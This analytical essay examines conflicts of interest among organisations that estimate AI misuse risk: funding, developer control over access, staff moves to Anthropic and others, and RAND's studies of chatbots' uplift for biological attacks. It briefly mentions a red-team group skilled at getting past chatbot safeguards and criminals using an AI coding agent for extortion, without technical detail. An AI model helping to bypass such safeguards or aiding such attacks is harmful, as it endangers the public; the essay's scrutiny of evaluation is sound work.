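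The Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio are also paying for a large trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This review is sensible because the findings could help an attacker, but outsiders would find it hard to tell why any results were delayed or missing.

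### FRI's confidential partnerships

FRI's work for developers is much harder to examine. Its chief executive has written that FRI has had some focused partnerships with AI companies and other decision-makers, and that its research has informed companies' policies on what safeguards their models need as they become more capable. FRI has also completed private research on AI and cybersecurity, some of which it intends to publish. It says it cannot share most of the details, although it has described its confidential work to its funders so that they can judge its value.

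He did not say whether the companies paid. Even if they did not, the arrangement matters to anyone who uses FRI's public figures, because a developer may have seen an estimate that the public has not, and outsiders can't tell whether the confidential estimates agree with the published ones. Suppose FRI made four private estimates for companies and published only the two that raised no objections. Both could be honest and carefully made and still give the public a misleading impression of the four.

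FRI regards its influence on companies as a sign of success. A commenter countered that the companies' policies are poor, or that companies ignore them when profits are at stake, and that advice from forecasters who think catastrophe unlikely may have made the policies worse. Confidentiality prevents either side from proving its case. Without revealing any forecasts, FRI could still disclose which developers it has worked with, whether each one paid, and who had the right to withhold the results.

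### RAND and SaferAI

It is unclear whether RAND or SaferAI refuses developers' money. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that the work was funded by gifts from philanthropic supporters and income from operations, and that donors and clients have no influence over findings. It refers readers to a full list of the funders of RAND's AI centre. The statement covers the funding of one report and does not commit RAND to refusing money from developers.

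According to its accounts, RAND receives less than $4.7 million a year from companies in all industries combined, so AI developers cannot be giving it more than that. Even part of that sum could matter to a single RAND centre, so the centre's own list of funders is a better source than RAND's overall accounts.

SaferAI has an obvious reason to refuse money from developers, because it publishes ratings of how well they manage risk, but it does not appear to have said publicly that it does. Manifund's account of SaferAI's fundraising covers philanthropic support, and SaferAI has withheld the full list of its funders. The table compares what is known about all five groups.

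| Group | Money from developers | Need for special access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes, for listed projects without prices | For some evaluations |
| SecureBio | Yes, in fees, licences and grants from the shared fund, plus the OpenAI Foundation's grant | High for tests before release |
| FRI | Confidential partnerships, with payment undisclosed | Low for its public panels |
| RAND | No refusal established; small at most for RAND as a whole | Depends on the study |
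| SaferAI | Unknown | Low, since its cyber models use published scores |

### Whether access matters more than payment

Kaufman thinks payment is the lesser problem. His biggest worry by far is that developers choose who may test their models and on what terms. An evaluator that hopes to return has a strong incentive to describe a company in ways it will like. He would prefer governments to require developers to admit evaluators, with official rules about which payments are acceptable.

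A good economic argument for his view is that a group that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, is a useful test case because it takes no funding from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading ones. It still depends on companies for access and for large amounts of free use of their models. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has listed that free access among its conflicting incentives.

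Access can also be worth more money to an evaluator than the developer's fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays an evaluator $300,000 a year and philanthropists give the evaluator $2 million because it can examine unreleased models. If a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to exclude the evaluator, the evaluator can expect to lose $60,000 in fees (0.2 × $300,000) and $400,000 in grants (0.2 × $2 million). Refusing the fee would remove only a small part of the financial pressure to avoid harsh reports.

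The same calculation gives a different result for a grant as large as the OpenAI Foundation's. If a harsh report reduced the chance of renewing $17.2 million by only five percentage points, the expected loss would be $860,000, nearly twice the fees and access-dependent grants combined. So Kaufman's ranking is convincing for ordinary evaluation fees but doubtful for the grant he was defending. Detection would lose the money, not the people writing the report, which is why the firewall matters so much.

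SecureBio returned to test GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the concern that developers drop their critics. Developers also have some reason to keep a tough evaluator, because praise from a lenient one isn't persuasive. However, the public record mostly covers evaluators that developers did invite. If a company quietly declined to ask one back, the only public sign might be the absence of a report.

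Developers influence the results more directly through the terms of access. Kaufman, who is not on the AI team, has the impression that developers often allow little time for testing because they want to release the model, or provide only a version with its safeguards on, which hides what the model could do without them. SecureBio had only about a week with GPT-5.5, whose frequent refusals limited what the testers could learn. The version of GPT-5.6 without trained refusals set a record on a task that the intended release version would not attempt. SecureBio could not have measured that ability if OpenAI had supplied only the release version. A report based on restricted access may therefore understate what a model can do, even if the testers are candid about everything they found.

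### Working without the developer's permission

A group that works from public data avoids most of these pressures. A developer that disliked SaferAI's cyber models, for example, could not have stopped SaferAI from building them. But public data may be old or incomplete, and SaferAI's BountyBench results were outdated.

| | Group that needs access | Group that uses public data |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer can do | Refuse the next test, shorten it or restrict the version | Publish fewer scores, or only favourable ones |
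| Likely error | Mild wording; missing findings where access was poor | Outdated estimates of ability; guesses about safeguards |
| Visible sign of trouble | A vague account of access, or no report | Old model names and missing results |

Outsiders can more easily correct the errors of groups that rely on public data. Anyone can notice that a score belongs to a superseded model and ask for a newer one, but no outsider can tell that an evaluator with access from the developer considered a harsher sentence and deleted it. However, groups that rely on public data cannot answer some of the most important questions, such as whether a model's safeguards will hold, and the developer can change those safeguards without publishing anything.

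Public data can also carry a developer's influence without the user's knowledge. In November 2024, a careful analyst could have downloaded FrontierMath's published results and truthfully declared no dealings with OpenAI, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Independence from developers has to extend to whoever built the test, so a risk model that uses benchmark scores should name each benchmark's sponsor as well as its own.

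## Staff moves, board seats and investments

Several people who lead, fund or used to work for these groups have also held positions at an AI developer. Most of the confirmed ties connect RAND, Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. In late 2023, RAND's president helped oversee Anthropic, and the grantmaker who had just recommended a $10.5 million gift to RAND very probably sat on Anthropic's board. No public evidence shows that any of these ties changed a figure, but they help readers decide which figures to check more closely.

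### How to map personal ties

It is best to list the people who could have changed the estimate: the authors, the managers who approved it, the directors who appoint those managers, and whoever recommended the grant. The next step is to look for any job, board seat, shareholding or close relationship each of them has had at a developer, with its start and end dates. The dates matter because a researcher who was discussing a job at OpenAI while drafting a study's conclusions had a serious conflict of interest, whereas one who left for OpenAI a year before the study began had no hand in it.

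Even official documents can get dates wrong. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. In a September letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, told RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that he was one of the Trust's five members, but Matheny had left the Trust nine months earlier. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Other details in the letter are useful, but each one needs checking.

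The ties in this table have support from company announcements, the people themselves, press reports or official letters.

| When | Who | Position at a developer or AI start-up | Connection with the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Holden Karnofsky | Director of OpenAI | Co-founded Open Philanthropy |
| September to December 2023 | Jason Matheny | Trustee at Anthropic | President of RAND |
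| Until November 2023 | Tasha McCauley | Director of OpenAI | Adjunct researcher at RAND |
| Until May 2024 | Luke Muehlhauser | Director of Anthropic | Recommended Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND |
| From January 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Employee of Anthropic | Co-founded Open Philanthropy |
| From April 2025 | Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | Founders of Mechanize | Worked at Epoch AI |
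| From November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Employee of Anthropic | Worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 |

### RAND, its donor and Anthropic

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny among the first five trustees in September 2023. Anthropic's board had chosen them, and the company planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Matheny's duties to both the Trust and RAND posed a problem. A trustee has to make sure that Anthropic balances profit against the public good, while RAND advises governments on rules that Anthropic must follow.

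Both duties applied that autumn, when RAND helped the White House draft an executive order on AI. President Biden signed the order on 30 October, and it required developers of the most capable models to report their safety tests. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies such as Anthropic. It also gave them more work, so it is hard to say whether loyalty to Anthropic would have led a trustee to support or oppose it.

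Matheny resigned as a trustee in December 2023 to preempt any conflict with RAND's policy work, according to a note from Anthropic quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. RAND (2026) still named him as its president in April. His resignation removes this particular concern for RAND's later work, including its 2026 tests of AI agents, but not for advice RAND gave while he was a trustee.

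Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. He recommended the $10.5 million gift of October 2023 and another of $2.5 million in 2024. In May 2024 he left Anthropic's board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* does not give the date Muehlhauser joined, but in it Daniela Amodei, the company's president, thanks him for his guidance during its "first phase of growth", so he was very likely already a director in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's record does not give the month of the second gift, so it is unclear whether he was still a director when he recommended it. A colleague, Trevor Levin, recommended a later gift of $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

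For about two months, the man who had proposed a large gift to RAND and the man who decided how to spend it probably both had formal roles in governing Anthropic. This does not mean that Anthropic steered RAND's research, because the gift went to broad programmes and a director who wanted a favourable estimate could have sought one more directly.

Shared outlook is a more plausible explanation. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner points out in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A donor who backs the same leader at two institutions may never need to ask him for anything. Matheny was the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre that, according to the same article, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy wrote in *RAND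 Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* that his work there and in government had impressed it.

### Grantmakers who joined Anthropic

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker that funds much of the outside work on AI risk, joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He therefore helps to write one of the policies that the outside work is meant to check.

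Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and used to share a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Mathews and Goldman describe these connections as much older than his job at Anthropic, so a record of job changes alone would date his tie to the company far too late. A check of an Open Philanthropy grant from 2022 or 2023 for links to Anthropic should therefore count the marriage, even though Karnofsky did not yet work there. The marriage matters most if he had a say in the grant.

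The second move, Carlsmith's from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, matters less. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character, which has little to do with estimating misuse. His time at Open Philanthropy is relevant to the five groups only if he influenced their grants. He was speaking for himself in the post, but he showed it to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.

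### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI models. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch AI, while the other two planned to stay for "another month or so". Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologised three months earlier for its secrecy about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

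Mechanize does not train the leading models, but the conflict is similar because someone who plans to sell benchmarks and training data to developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The founders must have begun planning before they announced the company, so the overlap probably lasted longer than the month or so after the announcement. Epoch AI could settle the question by stating when it learned of the plan and which projects the two men worked on afterwards.

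One critic saw the move as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been contributing directly to the development of more capable AI. The move is poor evidence of this, because people can use old skills for a new purpose. But the critic had a point about the research's effect. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI, though it says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

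The episode also shows that people in this field disagree about how dangerous AI is. The founders had for some time doubted the usual arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, stayed, but wrote during the controversy that he too had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. These views count against some critics' assumption that everyone with a grant from Coefficient Giving leans towards alarm.

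### SecureBio, FRI and SaferAI

Anjali Gopal probably moved from SecureBio to Anthropic, but the move does not belong in the table. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio* reports that she co-led SecureBio's AI project and then joined Anthropic's technical staff, citing SecureBio's team page. Gopal signed SecureBio's recommendations to a US standards agency with Esvelt and Jeyapragasan, which confirms her connection with SecureBio but not the later job. Without a date for the move, nobody can compare its timing with that of SecureBio's reports on Anthropic's models.

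Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, disclosed in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) that he had worked with Anthropic on evaluations through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also named the donor behind the research. Other authors could follow this example and improve on it by adding when the work took place and whether the developer paid for it.

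Esvelt left SecureBio's board in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, and Benjamin Mueller became both executive director and chairman. If Mueller still holds both posts, he chairs the board that supervises him. The other directors would then have to be the ones to object if a large donor or client pressured the testers.

Luca Righetti worked on both FRI's biological study and the estimate from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He is also a senior adviser to FRI, according to its chief executive. This is another reason not to treat the Centre's estimate as an outside check on FRI.

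SaferAI's more experienced staff come mostly from other fields, so they are less likely to have old friends at a developer or still own shares in one. They probably also know less first-hand about how developers work.

### Epoch AI's investments and staff shares

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It chose these stocks because they should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work would matter most. It does not give the size of the holding.

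The holding is probably a minor influence. If Epoch AI had $20 million in reserve and kept a tenth of it in such shares (both figures are invented), a 20% rise in their price would earn it $400,000, less than 2% of the grant it received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Any bias would be towards forecasts of rapid growth in AI, and would affect a misuse estimate only where the estimate uses those forecasts.

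A more practical concern is that Epoch AI has some information before investors do. It tests models for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, and it has consulted for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. An organisation that has seen a company's unpublished test results should not trade that company's shares. Leaving all investment decisions to an outside manager, or holding only broad funds, would largely solve the problem.

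Employees' own shares could have a stronger effect, because a gain that is trivial to an organisation may equal an analyst's annual salary. Epoch AI's statement about its investments covers only the organisation's money. The issue has become more pressing for all five groups because any analyst can now buy shares in Anthropic. Until November 2026, hardly anyone could own part of the company without having worked for it or invested privately.

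US federal ethics rules are a reasonable standard for comparison. They bar officials from working on matters that would affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Officials must also generally stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency approves. A nonprofit could adopt much the same rules. Before relying on a figure that compares developers, a reader can ask the group:

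- whether employees must declare shares in AI companies, including those of a spouse, and whether anyone who holds such shares may assess the company
- at what point an employee must report talks about a job with a developer and stop working on its models
- how long a new recruit from a developer must wait before assessing that developer
- whether the group records each time someone steps aside, and publishes the number

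The date when job talks begin matters more than a waiting period after the job starts, because a report that helped or hurt someone's chances of being hired may already be public by the time they resign.

### How a personal tie could bias an estimate

| Mechanism | Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | An analyst describes a possible employer too kindly | In the months before the move, the analyst judges that company more mildly than colleagues do from the same evidence |
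| Friendship or family | A developer gets the benefit of the doubt, or an early look at a draft | Reviewers reach a different verdict when they don't know whose model they are judging |
| Shared outlook | Nobody questions an assumption that everyone holds | People from outside the circle repeat the estimate and get a different answer |
| Inside knowledge | A former evaluator helps a developer to prepare for the old test | The developer's models do worse on new questions than on old ones, and rivals' models do not |

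Of these conflicts of interest, the hope of a job with a developer is the easiest to suspect and among the hardest to prove. That hope can be realistic even for someone whose role is to oversee a developer. Anthropic's *Tino Cuellar* describes a trustee who joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and then left it to work for the company. Hoping for a job could lead an analyst to soften findings, but it could also make the analyst harsher, since a developer may prefer to hire a tester who found serious faults. Only earlier drafts and the date when job talks began would show whether an analyst softened the wording.

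The test for leaked knowledge is easier to run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator has 100 private questions and writes 100 new ones after a colleague leaves for a developer. That developer's next model gets 60% of the old questions right and 40% of the new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap of 14 points or more only about one time in twenty. If other developers' models score about the same on both sets, the new questions are no harder, and the evaluator should stop using the old ones. The leak need not be deliberate, since someone who spent two years writing virology questions will remember what they cover.

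People can share an outlook without ever changing jobs, so there is no departure or start date to check, and a cooling-off period would not help. The best remedy is to have some estimates made by people trained and funded outside that circle.

### What former insiders know

Former insiders can also improve an estimate. Someone who has worked for a developer knows that several versions of a model may exist before release, which of them lack safeguards, and how much a public summary can leave out. An evaluator without this knowledge might accept a week of access to the wrong version and not realise what was missing. Board members and trustees also gain inside knowledge. Anthropic, for example, has promised to share the results of its tests for dangerous abilities with the Trust, so a trustee may see evidence that no outside modeller has.

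A former employee's knowledge of a developer is most useful when they are free to use it. They may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and may still own shares in the company. A group that recruits them can get much of the benefit at little risk by having them help plan tests and request access while colleagues write the conclusions.

Staff moves to developers can also benefit the public. A biosecurity specialist who leaves a nonprofit for a developer may improve the developer's internal tests more than another outside report would. But the nonprofit loses a scarce expert, and it may have to judge a former colleague's work in its next report.

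### Why a list of moves is not a rate

The table of ties does not show how often staff of these groups go to work for developers. It lists only people prominent enough for someone to write about, and leaves out everyone who stayed or who left for a university without an announcement. It also mixes employees of the five groups with employees of a funder.

The move of three people from Epoch AI to Mechanize is well documented, but it does not give a departure rate. Dividing three by the present staff of 34 would be wrong because the staff was different in 2025. Dividing by the founding team of seven that *Announcing Epoch* describes would also be wrong, because that team included only one of the three, Besiroglu.

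A proper count would mean following everyone who worked on AI risk at a group on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2024, for the same length of time, sorting their next employers into categories chosen in advance, and reporting how many people could not be traced. A second count would cover new recruits and where they had worked before. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) did something similar for 27 former US officials and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. A count for the five groups should therefore record each person's earlier jobs, because a biologist's first move into industry is more informative than an engineer's return to it.

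The result would still need to specify whether it is a share of all staff or of those who left. If a group had 30 such employees, ten left within two years and four of those joined developers, then 13% of the staff moved to a developer, but so did 40% of the leavers. With only ten leavers, the long-run share of leavers who join developers could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the count would have to pool several groups to be of much use. It would also need a comparison group, such as AI researchers at universities, because developers also hire from elsewhere.

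## Whether method choices follow the funders

No public evidence shows that a funder told any of the five groups what to find. The results of RAND's best known study of AI and biological weapons were more reassuring than a donor worried about AI would presumably have hoped. Funders more plausibly influence which dangers researchers study, and whether a study includes the comparison that could show that the danger is overstated.

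### The charge

On 14 December 2023, six members of the US House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plans to fund AI safety research. They objected that NIST had announced no competition for the grants. They also wrote that outside groups in this field often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

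The letter was about evidence and procedure, and it was the press that made the link with money. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reported, on the word of two unnamed people, that RAND was one of the intended recipients, and that it had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics told Politico that RAND's leaders and their donor overrate catastrophic risks for which there is little evidence. In a later version of the article, RAND answered that the committee had misrepresented its report, and that the report had been peer reviewed like all its others. Both sides could be right, because RAND arranges its own peer review, which is not the same as a journal's.

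The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a more detailed case in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after following every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. 1a3orn reasoned that, to support this conclusion, the evidence would have to show that a model gives people information they can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what now stops attackers.

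The most cited experiment did not test either point. Students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, but no second group looked for the same information with a search engine. Two of the experiment's authors worked at SecureBio. A later study by SecureBio researchers also lacked a search-engine group. Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other organisations in the chain of citations.

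1a3orn considered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted an answer but funded grantees who designed their experiments poorly, or it might have been paying for respectable citations and received them. Either way, the experiments would have produced the same alarming result whether or not the danger was real, and that criticism is hard to answer.

One author of the later SecureBio study largely accepted the criticism. The author wrote that a search-engine group would have made the work much more rigorous, and that the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that the open models of the time made attacks by non-experts significantly more likely, but still expected future models to.

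The suggestion that Open Philanthropy paid for research to get citations supporting its view of AI risk held up less well. One commenter, who had worked for 18 months at an organisation it funded, could remember only one project that Open Philanthropy had asked for. Another commenter, Smith, pointed out that it had also paid for research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk.

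A shared outlook fits these facts better, as it does Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. Researchers who worry about the same danger read and cite one another, so bias can enter after the research is finished, through which findings they repeat. 1a3orn found almost no discussion on this community's forums of a paper arguing that developing a weapon is a much bigger obstacle than knowing how to make one. The paper came from an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy also funded.

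### RAND's three reports

The report that troubled the committee was a preliminary one that RAND published in October 2023. It gave examples of chatbots discussing how to obtain dangerous agents, and left open whether the answers added anything to what was already online. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the full results in January 2024. Twelve main teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team could use only the internet, and two others could also use a chatbot, each a different one.

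The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed them for two days, and scored them again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 instead of 5.

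Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weaker than one of "no difference", especially with 12 teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A study of this size would have had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if it was about 1.4 points or more. RAND's own summary, quoted by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the stronger claim that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. That may overstate the finding in a way that makes the risk seem lower.

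Other features of the experiment make the result harder to read:

- One chatbot refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to Google. The result therefore partly reflects the safeguards of mid-2023, and says less about what the models knew.
- One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario, and scored lowest of the four. Without that scenario, the teams with chatbots would have trailed by nearly 0.6 points.
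- The 12 teams' scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team, skilled at getting past safeguards, scored 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues put its biological score down mainly to careful reading of published research. Only four specialists scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

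This result counts against the idea that the donor's money decided RAND's findings. A researcher who wanted an alarming result could have left out the internet-only teams, as the SecureBio studies did. The preliminary report strengthens this point, because it had the same authors and donor and described the same exercise. In October the researchers had worrying answers from chatbots and nothing to compare them with. By January they had the comparison, and they concluded that answers of this kind mostly repeated what anyone could find online.

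A reader might start with even odds that donors steer RAND's results, and guess that a steered study would report no difference 20% of the time and an unsteered one 60% of the time. The January finding of no difference should then lower the probability of steering from 50% to 25%. It is much weaker evidence about whether donors influence the choice of subject, since RAND was studying AI and biological weapons either way.

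The message changed when Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that existing models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND published the paper on 31 December 2025, and a first version had appeared in June. Brent and McKelvey questioned the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. They cited, among other examples, a Norwegian extremist who had carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They then held long conversations with three models from 2024, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

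| RAND report | Models | Method | Group without AI | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, preliminary | Two chatbots of summer 2023 | Examples from the team exercise | Results not yet reported | Possible help with planning |
| January 2024 | The same two chatbots | Scored plans from 12 main teams | Four teams | No significant difference |
| 2025 | Three models of 2024 | Case studies and conversations | None | Increased risk |

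Of the three reports, only the two without results from a comparison group were worrying. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the models in the last one were much better. But showing an "increase" requires a comparison, because conversations with a model cannot show how far the same user would have got without it.

Opinion elsewhere moved in roughly the same direction. In January 2024, a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk, because they gave no information beyond what was on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quoted that finding in December and agreed with it for the models then available to the public. By October 2025, an international group of experts wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons, though they called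 the evidence limited and contested. Better models are therefore enough to explain RAND's change of message, without any donor influence. However, the agreement is not entirely independent, since the experts relied partly on results from SecureBio's virology test.

Someone could, at little expense, repeat Brent and McKelvey's conversations using chatbots from 2023 to help separate the effect of the method from that of progress in AI. If the older chatbots also seemed to give good guidance, the method would explain much of the alarm. If they failed where the 2024 models had succeeded, progress in AI would explain more of it.

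Repeating the team exercise with current models would be more informative but much more expensive. The 15 teams, including the three extra ones, could use up to 3,600 hours of researchers' time, not counting scoring. Money probably does affect the choice of method here, because a donor can get an alarming answer without preferring one, just by paying for the cheaper study instead. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio are funding a counterexample, a large laboratory trial of novices that could come out either way.

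### Five choices and their possible causes

Four of the five groups share a major donor, yet FRI surveys forecasters, SecureBio writes laboratory questions, Epoch AI collects data, and RAND has run exercises with teams. Staff training explains these differences better than funding does, since forecasting researchers ask for forecasts and virologists write virology tests. But several groups have some choices in common, and a sceptic could suspect that the donor influenced each of those choices.

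The funding explanation is most convincing for the choice to study rare catastrophes instead of common harms, because Coefficient Giving funds AI work largely to prevent catastrophes. A group that wanted to study everyday fraud would have had to find much of its money elsewhere. SaferAI is a partial exception, since its first models cover invoice fraud and ransomware, which are ordinary crimes. Murray and colleagues give a technical reason for leaving out diffuse harms such as job losses. Their method follows a sequence of events to a definite harm, so it does not suit effects that build up gradually across an economy.

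Governments also pay for tests of biological risk, which suggests that the subject appeals to more than philanthropists. This would be stronger evidence if governments had chosen the subject without advice from the same groups. In his letter to RAND, Ted Cruz of the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that a senior RAND official had made six recommendations to Congress in September 2023, and that all six appeared in the president's executive order on AI the following month. Officials may have adopted them because they found them sensible, but the government did not form its priorities independently of RAND's.

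**Uplift instead of absolute risk.** Critics also ask for uplift to be measured. 1a3orn's first requirement, for example, is that a model must offer more than a library or a search engine. RAND's most reassuring result came from measuring uplift. Uplift is also the right quantity for judging a developer, which is responsible only for the danger its model adds. A donor who wanted attention might still like uplift, because a multiple of the baseline risk can sound frightening even when the baseline is tiny. Publishing the multiple without the baseline would be suspicious, but the main FRI and SaferAI studies give both.

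Using expert judgment instead of incident records lets an organiser choose experts who share the donor's fears. In biology, though, the lack of data is enough to explain the choice. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. No statistical method could estimate the probability of a pandemic from those records. SaferAI also gives scarce data as its reason for asking experts.

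The same explanation is weaker for cyberattacks, which happen every day. Companies hold detailed records of them, and the obstacles to using those records are access and cost. A donor could pay for a shared collection of incidents or keep paying for panels, which are quicker to set up. If donors keep choosing panels, the reason may be convenience, without anyone expecting or wanting a particular conclusion.

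Developers have paid for some of the benchmarks used to estimate misuse risk, and could gain from ones that miss what their models do. Donors could equally like benchmarks because they produce a steady supply of rising scores. Convenience is a simpler explanation for their use, since a benchmark gives a number within days and anyone can compare it with last year's. Benchmarks are also criticized both for understating risk and for overstating it, so a donor who wanted to push estimates in one direction would have chosen a more predictable tool. Brent and McKelvey think that inadequate benchmarks create a false sense of security, while *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that a high score may mean little, because a person with access to information would still have to produce and release an agent.

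**Withheld details.** Secrecy can protect a weak claim from scrutiny, as the House members suspected, but it can also protect the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) said that secrecy rules and bans on testing left the real effect of AI on such weapons unclear, and that key evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties was confidential.

Readers can often tell whether safety explains a group's secrecy by looking at what it withheld. Safety can justify hiding how an attack would work, but not how many people took part, whether there was a comparison group, how the results varied, or who paid. RAND's 2024 report, for example, gives every team's score but almost nothing that would help an attacker. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the SecureBio studies had no search-engine group, since the researchers could have run one and withheld the same details. Outsiders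 can see no safety reason for SaferAI's missing list of funders.

### A university group with the same problem

If donors determined methods, a group with other funding should make different choices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. All six authors work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and two of them also led the survey of open problems in AI risk modelling. They wanted a way to decide when an AI model's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable.

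Their method is similar to SaferAI's. They propose a Bayesian network that includes benchmark results among its inputs and relies on experts where data is missing. They found that most developers' cyber thresholds are also based on capability, although Meta's describe outcomes. A preference for measuring capability is therefore not limited to groups whose donors are worried about AI risk.

The Berkeley team made different choices about what to include. Its worked example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. This is an everyday crime, far from a rare catastrophe. The team's network includes defences such as email filtering, whereas SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same. The team also cites an experiment in which an AI model identified 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms, which shows that AI can help defenders too.

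There isn't enough evidence to attribute the difference to funding. The Berkeley team built only an illustrative example, which links such factors to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. Its members say that nobody yet has a standard way to turn test results into probabilities. SaferAI had to finish nine models, and holding defences fixed made that easier. The Berkeley study's acknowledgements don't list a funder, so readers would need to ask the centre who paid for the study before using it as an independently funded comparison.

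The two groups also know each other's work. Jackson and colleagues cite several SaferAI papers and thank Anna Wisakanto, who had written about tiers of AI risk with SaferAI's Siméon Campos and James Gealy. Methods can spread through such contacts without a donor's involvement.

Like SaferAI, the Berkeley team wants better data on real incidents. Its two opening examples are a criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month and a state-backed spying campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, so outsiders would again depend on a developer for the evidence.

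### Sponsorship in medicine and accounting

The best evidence that money can affect research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of health research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable effectiveness results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

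The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and somewhat better on keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. The bias therefore seems to come from choices that the checks don't cover. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Likewise, someone checking a misuse estimate should spend more time on what the group compared and left out than on the arithmetic.

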